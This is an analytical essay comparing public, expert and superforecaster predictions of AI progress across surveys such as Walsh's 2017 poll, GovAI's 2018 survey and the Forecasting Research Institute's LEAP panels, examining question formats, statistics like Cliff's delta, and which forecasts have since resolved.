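The 2019 analysts combined the curves using a method that produces a steeper curve than averaging, so the 5% is probably too low for a fair comparison. The 2016 researchers, whose curves were averaged, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. Even so, the gap for the first two dates is very large.

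A tendency to answer near the middle of the scale would raise the public's ten-year answers if people privately thought HLMI unlikely by 2028. At 50 years it would lower them, because the average of 80% is already above the middle, yet the public's average was still 17 points above the researchers'. For 2068, 823 of the 2,000 respondents chose the top band, a chance above 95%, which people who were hedging would not choose.

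Americans in 2018 probably did expect HLMI sooner than machine learning researchers did, as GovAI's comparison found, but the 35-year gap is unreliable. It depends on the public's ten-year answers, which look much like its answers about everything else, and on researchers' forecasts, which differed by 44 years depending on where the researchers had studied.

### Researchers and the readers of one article

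Walsh avoided most of these problems by giving experts and non-experts the same questionnaire between 20 January and 5 February 2017. He got replies from 200 authors at two AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience. Everyone first sorted 70 occupations by whether they were at risk of automation in the next two decades, then estimated the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

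| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |

The AI researchers' dates for a 10% and a 50% chance were twice as far from 2017 as the readers' dates. Readers also thought more of the 70 occupations were at risk, but the difference was smaller. Their average was 36.5, against 31.1 for the AI researchers and 29.0 for the robotics researchers.

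The dates are less precise than they look. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the options. The median AI researcher's 50% date lies between 2050 and 2075 and the median reader's between 2030 and 2040, so the gap could be anything from 10 to 45 years. The experts' 90% dates are even less precise, because 2109 and 2150 both fall under "after 2100".

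The bigger weakness is the sample of readers. They found the survey at the end of an article about an AI program that had beaten top poker players. The article also discussed a well-known report on which jobs could be automated, and readers were then asked to help find the "wisdom of the crowd" by taking part. Walsh didn't ask about their backgrounds, but the site's readership is unusual. Of its readers, 85% have at least an undergraduate degree, 59% are under 44 and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more. More than a third live in Australia. Respondents had also chosen to read about AI and, unlike the researchers, had read about one of its successes just before forecasting a date.

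Walsh concludes that public expectations may need dampening, but he surveyed a narrower group than the public. His results support the direction of the difference between these readers and these researchers, but not the direction or size of any difference between the public and researchers.

Walsh's results are still useful as a check on GovAI's. Walsh's readers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2026, while GovAI's public gave it a 50% chance. The readers were dating an easier event and had more reason to be excited about AI, so one would expect their dates to be earlier. The most likely explanation is the question format, because Walsh asked for years and GovAI for probabilities. Researchers give earlier dates when they name years, but lay people seem to give later ones. If so, GovAI's format exaggerated the public's optimism rather than understating it. Two surveys of different people can't establish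 this, but it fits the middling answers GovAI's respondents gave to other questions.

The choice of experts matters as much as the choice of readers. Walsh copied his HLMI question from the earlier survey of four expert groups, whose 170 respondents gave 2040 as their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI. That is within a year of the median for his readers and 21 years before the median for his AI researchers. The largest of the four groups, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, where 64% of delegates answered, compared with 31% of everyone invited to take the survey. Walsh suspected that people who work on general intelligence are predisposed to expect it early.

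He also describes a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, who asked fellows of the main American AI association about superintelligence. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, and a quarter said "never". Superintelligence is a much harder milestone than HLMI, so the poll doesn't show which group was typical. But someone in 2017 could have made the public look as cautious as the experts by citing the 2040 date, or naive by citing Etzioni's poll.

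### Newer polls beside newer experts

Readers can similarly compare either of two 2025 polls of Americans, by Bryson Gillette and Public First, with the Cybernews poll of researchers from October 2026 or LEAP's expert survey from that spring.

Each pairing of a public poll with an expert survey gives a different impression:

| | Cybernews researchers: 46% say now or within two years | LEAP experts: median of 2050, if before 2100 |
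|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette: 49% of the public say within two years | About the same | Public much faster |
| Public First: 21% of the public say before 2030 | Public slower | Unclear |

The Bryson Gillette and Cybernews surveys come closest to being comparable, because both described a system that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. But the researchers answered about a year later, so "within two years" meant by autumn 2028 for them and by autumn 2027 for the public. The margin of error for the 103 researchers is also about ten points in either direction. The results are compatible with the public expecting somewhat faster progress than the researchers, somewhat slower progress or the same, so they don't establish the direction or size of any difference.

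Bryson Gillette's public and LEAP's experts gave very different forecasts, but they were not forecasting the same event. LEAP's definition of AGI is far more demanding, and its question requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists. Bryson Gillette's 49% is also a share of respondents, whereas LEAP's 2050 is a date derived from probabilities. If everyone in a group thought AGI had a 40% chance of arriving within two years, they would all pick a later date when asked when they expect it, and the poll would report 0%. If everyone thought the chance was 60%, it would report 100%. A share of 49% can therefore go with many different average probabilities, and this pairing also supports neither conclusion.

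Public First and Cybernews together suggest that the public expects slower AI progress than researchers do, by 25 points or more. The polls were again taken at different times, and the researchers had seen more of AI's progress when they answered. A stronger reason for doubt is that Bryson Gillette and Public First both surveyed the American public in the same year and got results 28 points apart, even though the poll with the higher figure asked about a shorter deadline. If two polls of the same public can differ by more than the supposed gap between the public and researchers, that gap doesn't show which group expects faster progress.

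In the Swedish survey, 72% of respondents said that AI would not lead to machines that can do all types of jobs. This doesn't show that the Swedish public is more sceptical than ESPAI's researchers, because the researchers were never asked to choose between "will" and "will not". About half of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a near-zero chance by 2100, and many of them might also have chosen "will not". To compare the two groups, somebody would need to ask researchers the Swedish question.

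## Comparisons within one questionnaire

When one survey asks several groups the same question in the same month, differences in definition, answer format or date cannot explain the gap between their answers. Differences in effort, recruitment and how people read the question still can. LEAP is the largest survey of this kind on AI. Its median expert expected the best AI model to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, while its median member of the public expected 50%. For the share of working hours assisted by AI in 2030, the median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the public. Murphy and colleagues report that chance would produce either gap in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

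The two groups' answers overlap a good deal. A quarter of the public expected a FrontierMath score of 70% or more, and a quarter of the experts expected 60% or less.

The table compares the three groups' forecasts on other LEAP questions. The forecasts for taxis and drugs come from Murphy and colleagues. Those for data centres and small companies come from a late 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The last two rows come from the spring 2026 survey.

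| Median forecast, unless stated | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of new US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of very large data centres worldwide, 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year when three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
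| Year when AI succeeds 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale up to 10 (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public expected less than the experts in every row except the one about tiny companies. It expected more than the superforecasters for driverless taxis and tiny companies, and less in the other four rows.

On the impact scale, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. In summer 2025 the superforecasters' mean was 7.50, about midway between the public's 7.18 and the experts' 7.86. By spring 2026 the superforecasters' mean had nearly reached the experts', so the main gap was between the public and the other two groups.

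The table omits AGI because the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the spring 2026 survey gives a median year for the experts and the superforecasters but not for the public. The answers on eight-hour tasks and the impact scale both suggest that the public's year would be later. Neither is a forecast of AGI, though, and researchers' answers about HLMI and FAOL show that forecasts for one milestone can be a poor guide to forecasts for another.

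### What the 16% measures

Murphy and colleagues report that an expert is 16% more likely than chance would suggest to predict faster progress than a member of the public. This figure measures how often an expert's forecast is the higher of the two, not how much more progress experts expect.

The statistic behind it is called Cliff's delta. Take one expert and one member of the public at random, compare their forecasts, and repeat for every possible pair. Then

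δ = P(expert's forecast is higher) − P(public forecast is higher).

δ would be 0 if the two groups' answers had the same distribution, and 1 if every expert gave a higher forecast than every member of the public. At δ = 0.16, if each expert is paired with each member of the public, the expert gives the higher forecast in 58 pairs out of 100, counting each tie as half. The gap can be wider on particular questions. For working hours, δ is 0.29, so the expert's forecast is higher in about 64 or 65 pairs out of 100. The experts' median on that question is nearly twice the public's, but the member of the public still gives the higher forecast in more than a third of the pairs.

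The statistic doesn't account for how far apart two forecasts are. If a layperson says 50%, an expert who says 51% counts the same as one who says 95%. It is a good measure of how well you could guess someone's group from their forecast, and in this case you could not guess very well.

The institute's other headline figure, that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts, has a different weakness, which is that the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions. LEAP asks about several years in each question, and often for a low, middle and high estimate for each year. The question about AI-discovered drugs supplies nine of the 68 forecasts. The public expected significantly more progress than the experts in four of those nine and less in three, and the difference was not significant in the other two. Because the public expected more progress in only about 14 of the 68 forecasts,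 this one question accounts for more than a quarter of those cases. Without it, the public would have expected less progress than the experts in a larger share of the forecasts.

The tally also depends on how many people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. At these sizes, a δ of about 0.08 between experts and the public is statistically significant by the usual test, but a δ between experts and superforecasters has to reach about 0.16. As a result, a δ of 0.14 between experts and superforecasters counted as no difference in one drug forecast for 2027, while a δ of 0.09 between experts and the public counted as a disagreement in another.

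This matters for the claim that superforecasters agree with experts while the public does not. Experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts, and experts and the public in 9%. But the average δ was 0.098 between experts and superforecasters and 0.16 between experts and the public, so the public was further from the experts, but by much less than the percentages imply.

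### Gaps that grow with the date

On FrontierMath, the gap between the experts and the public gets wider with each later date. The best score when LEAP asked was 19%.

| By the end of | Experts | Public | Gap in points | Public's expected gain as a share of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 4 | 67% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | 17 | 53% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 55% |

The gap in points grows sixfold, mostly because the two groups start from the same number but expect different rates of improvement from the outset. The last column removes this effect. From 2027 on, the public expected a little over half the improvement that experts expected, and that share stays about the same.

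The median forecasts for driverless taxis were 7% among experts and 5% among the public for 2027, and 20% and 12% for 2030. The δ rose from 0.16 to 0.26. For 2030, the groups disagreed more about how far the taxis might spread than about the minimum to expect. The δ was 0.12 for the low estimate, which respondents thought the taxis would probably exceed, and 0.35 for the high estimate, which they thought the taxis would probably not reach.

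On the drug question, the order of the groups even reverses. For 2027, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of sales of recently approved drugs, and the experts expected 1.6%. For 2030, the medians did not differ significantly. For 2040, the experts' forecast was higher, at 25% against the public's 15%. Several panelists' explanations show why an expert's forecast might start low. One wrote that approval usually takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have reached the last stage of trials. Someone who knows this will forecast a very low share for 2027, however much they expect from AI later.

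The public expects faster progress in drug discovery than experts do for 2027 but slower progress for 2040, so a survey that asked about only one of those years would have given a correct result but missed the reversal.

On the drug question, the public's answers change less with the date than the experts' do. The same is true of the public in GovAI's 2018 survey. Its median forecast for HLMI rose by 34 points between the ten-year and fifty-year answers, while the researchers' combined forecast in 2019 rose by 58 points over nearly the same years. People whose forecasts change little with the date will seem to expect faster progress than experts when a survey asks about years in which experts expect little, and slower progress when it asks about years in which experts expect a lot. This might explain part of the reversal between 2018 and 2025, but not all of it, because GovAI's public still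 gave HLMI a higher probability than the researchers did at fifty years.

### Eight hours by 2037, three hours by December

The groups' answers to the two questions about METR's benchmark seem contradictory at first. Their medians for the end of 2026 were almost the same, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, but the years they forecast for reaching eight hours ranged from 2028 to 2037.

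One way to compare these answers is to convert them into a doubling time, the number of months it takes the task length to double. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, so a forecast of 3 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of a little over eight months. The table gives each group's doubling time for that period and for the period from the end of 2026 to the middle of the year in which the group expected eight hours.

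| Months per doubling | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| From then until eight hours | 34 | 15 | 89 |

The three groups forecast almost the same speed of progress until December. After that, their answers imply that progress slows to about half that speed for the superforecasters, a fifth for the experts, and less than a tenth for the public. It seems unlikely that over a thousand people expect progress to slow abruptly on January 1.

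Part of this must come from combining medians of separate answers. The formats also differ, because the first answer is a length and the second is a year. I suspect the two questions made people think about different things. People who see a current figure of 1.5 hours and forecast eight months ahead are probably inclined to extend the trend. "When will AI do a full day's work?" sounds more like the big questions about jobs and human-level AI, and people may answer it from their general view of the technology.

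If that is right, the near agreement on 2026 is weak evidence that the groups share a view of AI, because the starting figure left them little room to disagree. The seven-year gap between the experts and the public is more informative about their general expectations than about METR's benchmark.

All three groups may have underestimated the pace of progress. One expert in LEAP's first survey wrote that METR's results implied a four- to tenfold improvement every year, and Murphy and colleagues noted that the actual rate was probably in that range, though with considerable uncertainty. That is a doubling every three and a half to six months. If the 80% measure grew at this pace from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR published in May 2026, it would reach eight hours between October 2026 and January 2027.

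### Unfamiliar numbers, or doubts about AI's effects

Perhaps the public forecasts less progress because it is unfamiliar with the quantities being forecast. Few people have heard of FrontierMath, and someone who doesn't know what a score of 19% means may forecast a number close to it. If this were the main reason, the gaps between public and expert forecasts should be widest for the most obscure questions.

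The public and experts sometimes give similar forecasts even on obscure questions. Data centre capacity in gigawatts is about as obscure as anything LEAP asks about, yet the public expected 84% of the growth that the experts expected. All three medians fall within the International Energy Agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts, so anyone who looked it up would have found a similar figure. The groups also gave similar forecasts on the Millennium Prize problems. For the share of scientific papers that engage with AI in 2030, Murphy and colleagues write that the public expected two thirds as much as the experts, but the medians in their footnotes are closer. In physics, the public median was 27% and the expert median was 32%. In both materials science and medicine, they were 30% and 37%.

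Taxis and office work are far more familiar, yet in both the public expected only about 50–60% as much growth as experts did. So unfamiliarity explains at most a small part of the gap between public and expert forecasts.

Another explanation is that the public is more doubtful about how much AI will change than about how good it will get. Most LEAP questions depend on both. A forecast of how much AI will be used at work, for example, depends on what the software can do, but also on employers, habits and laws. LEAP's tenth survey, in June and July 2026, partly separates the two by asking respondents what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow, or if it were rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million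 people in 2023. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected fewer deaths if progress is rapid, but the difference between the two cases was smaller.

That result doesn't reflect how fast the public thinks AI will improve, because the question fixed the speed. People who expect the speed of AI progress to make less difference will forecast less change in health or work, even if they agree with the experts about the speed itself. LEAP's question about the 2030 scenarios fits this explanation, because the public gave slightly more weight to rapid progress than the experts did, though that question has its own problems. The FrontierMath forecasts don't fit it, because a test score doesn't depend on employers or hospitals, and the public's forecast was still 25 points lower. I think the public probably doubts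 both the speed of progress and the size of its effects. If so, the tally of 68 forecasts, which mixes capabilities with uses and effects, probably overstates how much slower the public expects the technology itself to improve.

### The economic survey and the Pew survey

In their survey on AI and the American economy, Karger and Kuusela also gave one questionnaire to academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected the same economic growth of 2.5% a year, more than the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

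This agreement doesn't contradict LEAP. Growth in a rich country rarely stays far from 2% or 3% for long, so forecasts of it have much less room to differ than forecasts of a share that could be anything from 2% to 100%. Growth also depends on much besides AI, so two people could both forecast 2.5% even if one expects AI to add a percentage point to a weak economy and the other expects it to add nothing to a strong one.

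The survey also asked about a rapid scenario, in which experts expected annual growth of around 4%. LEAP's tenth survey asked its experts nearly the same question, and their median forecast for advanced economies in 2050 was 5%. The forecasts differ by only one point even though they came from different panels and the first covers only the United States, which suggests that experts don't give very different answers to similar questions in different questionnaires.

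Expert opinion can be similar in two surveys while public opinion differs widely. For its 2025 report on AI experts and American adults, the Pew Research Center asked both groups the same questions in the second half of 2024. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When LEAP asked about AI's effect on the country over the same span in spring 2026, 57.5% of its experts and 42.0% of its public panel expected a positive one. The expert results are almost identical, but the public results are 25 points apart. Nearly two years separate the surveys and the answer options may have differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that Pew recruits its public respondents at random, while LEAP's panelists had already volunteered for long forecasting projects. These answers are opinions that no event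 can prove right, so they don't directly measure who expects faster progress. But if people who view AI more favorably also forecast more progress, ordinary Americans' forecasts would be further from the experts' than those of LEAP's public panel.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In the institute's 2022 tournament on global risks, participants gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

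| Median probability by | Superforecasters (27–32 people) | All experts (12–15) | AI experts among them (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The experts gave AGI by 2050 more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, but only about 13 experts answered. With 13 answers, the median of the wider population they came from could plausibly lie anywhere between the third-lowest and third-highest answers. With five answers, even the range from the lowest to the highest is slightly too narrow for the usual 95% confidence. Experts also dropped out of the tournament much more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been an unusual group.

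The direction of the gap is plausible, because the same experts and superforecasters disagreed in the same way about other AI questions. But its size is almost useless as a measure of what AI experts believed in 2022.

By spring 2026 the gap in timing had disappeared. Without assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, LEAP's experts gave it about a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' conditional date was three years earlier, so their chance by 2050 must be a little above 40%, about twice the figure from 2022. Their probability for 2100 had risen only from 74.8% to 80%. The events aren't the same, since one question depended on a philosopher's judgment and the other on the judgment of a majority of the panel, and the later definition was much more detailed. But the superforecasters seem to expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022 without being much surer that it will happen.

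### Which forecasts have met a result

Few results so far allow the groups to be compared, and the 2022 tournament has the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts of its 169 participants on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts did equally well overall. The questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so this result is about forecasting in general. On AI, both groups underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuaLITY, a test of understanding long texts. According to one LEAP panelist, the best MATH score rose from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024.

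That tournament had no public group on these questions. FrontierMath at the end of 2025 is the first LEAP question on which both expert and public forecasts can be checked, and it shows how much can depend on a single release. The record rose to 29% in August 2025 and was still 29% when Murphy and colleagues published in November, halfway between the public's forecast of 27% and the experts' 31%. In December, OpenAI reported about 40% for its new GPT-5.2.

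The table applies a simple version of LEAP's scoring rule for quantities to each group's median estimates. Lower is better.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high estimate for the end of 2025 | 23%, 31%, 41% | 20%, 27%, 35% |
| Penalty if the result is 29% | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Penalty if the result is 40% | 9.0 | 15.3 |

If the result is 29%, the public's forecast is slightly better because its range was narrower. The experts do much better if the result is 40%, which is just below their high estimate and well above the public's. A few weeks at the end of the year decided which group looked wiser, and one question is very weak evidence about either group.

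Later results favour the experts more clearly. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared Tier 4 saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. Tier 4 is harder than the three tiers that LEAP asked about, so the model has almost certainly passed the 75% that the experts expected on those tiers by the end of 2030, and the 50% that the public expected. Epoch has corrected a large share of the problems since the survey, so the scores do not measure exactly the same thing. Even so, both groups expected progress about four years too late, and the public's forecast was further off.

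Experts also underestimated progress on the coding benchmark in LEAP's fourth survey, and this became clear sooner. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute post pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and one lucky answer would add almost seven points. The exact score therefore shouldn't be given much weight, but the small number of problems doesn't explain why a forecast for 2030 was reached about five years early. The post doesn't give the public's forecast, so we can't use this result to tell whether experts or the public forecast better.

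METR's result from May 2026 has already settled part of another question, on which the groups' medians were only half an hour apart. The longest task at the end of 2026 can't be shorter than 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the public's median of 3 hours is at least 6 minutes too low. The experts' median of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 could still be right.

Some results won't distinguish between the groups' forecasts. The experts gave a 10% chance of success on the Millennium Prize question by 2027, and the other groups largely agreed. OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prize problems, could test that forecast early, but a success would surprise all the groups about equally.

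In its fifth LEAP survey, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its running test of predictions about real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers, and that the full report was more nuanced than the institute's summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how they are described, but a similar complaint arose over the scenario question. By July 2026 the institute was saying that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable", which is a weaker claim than being equal. The same is true of the comparison between experts and superforecasters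 in LEAP. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

If that holds up, it will affect the surveys, because anyone with half an hour, expert or not, can now ask a forecasting agent for an answer. The two groups' forecasts would then become more similar, and a shrinking gap would no longer show that their beliefs had converged.

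The experts have been less wrong than the public where both can be checked, but rapid progress makes whichever group expects more of it look more accurate. A fairer test needs questions where progress is slower than expected. The longer-range questions from the 2022 tournament, which resolve in 2030, may provide some. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes a plan to use the tournament's longer-range questions to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the far future.
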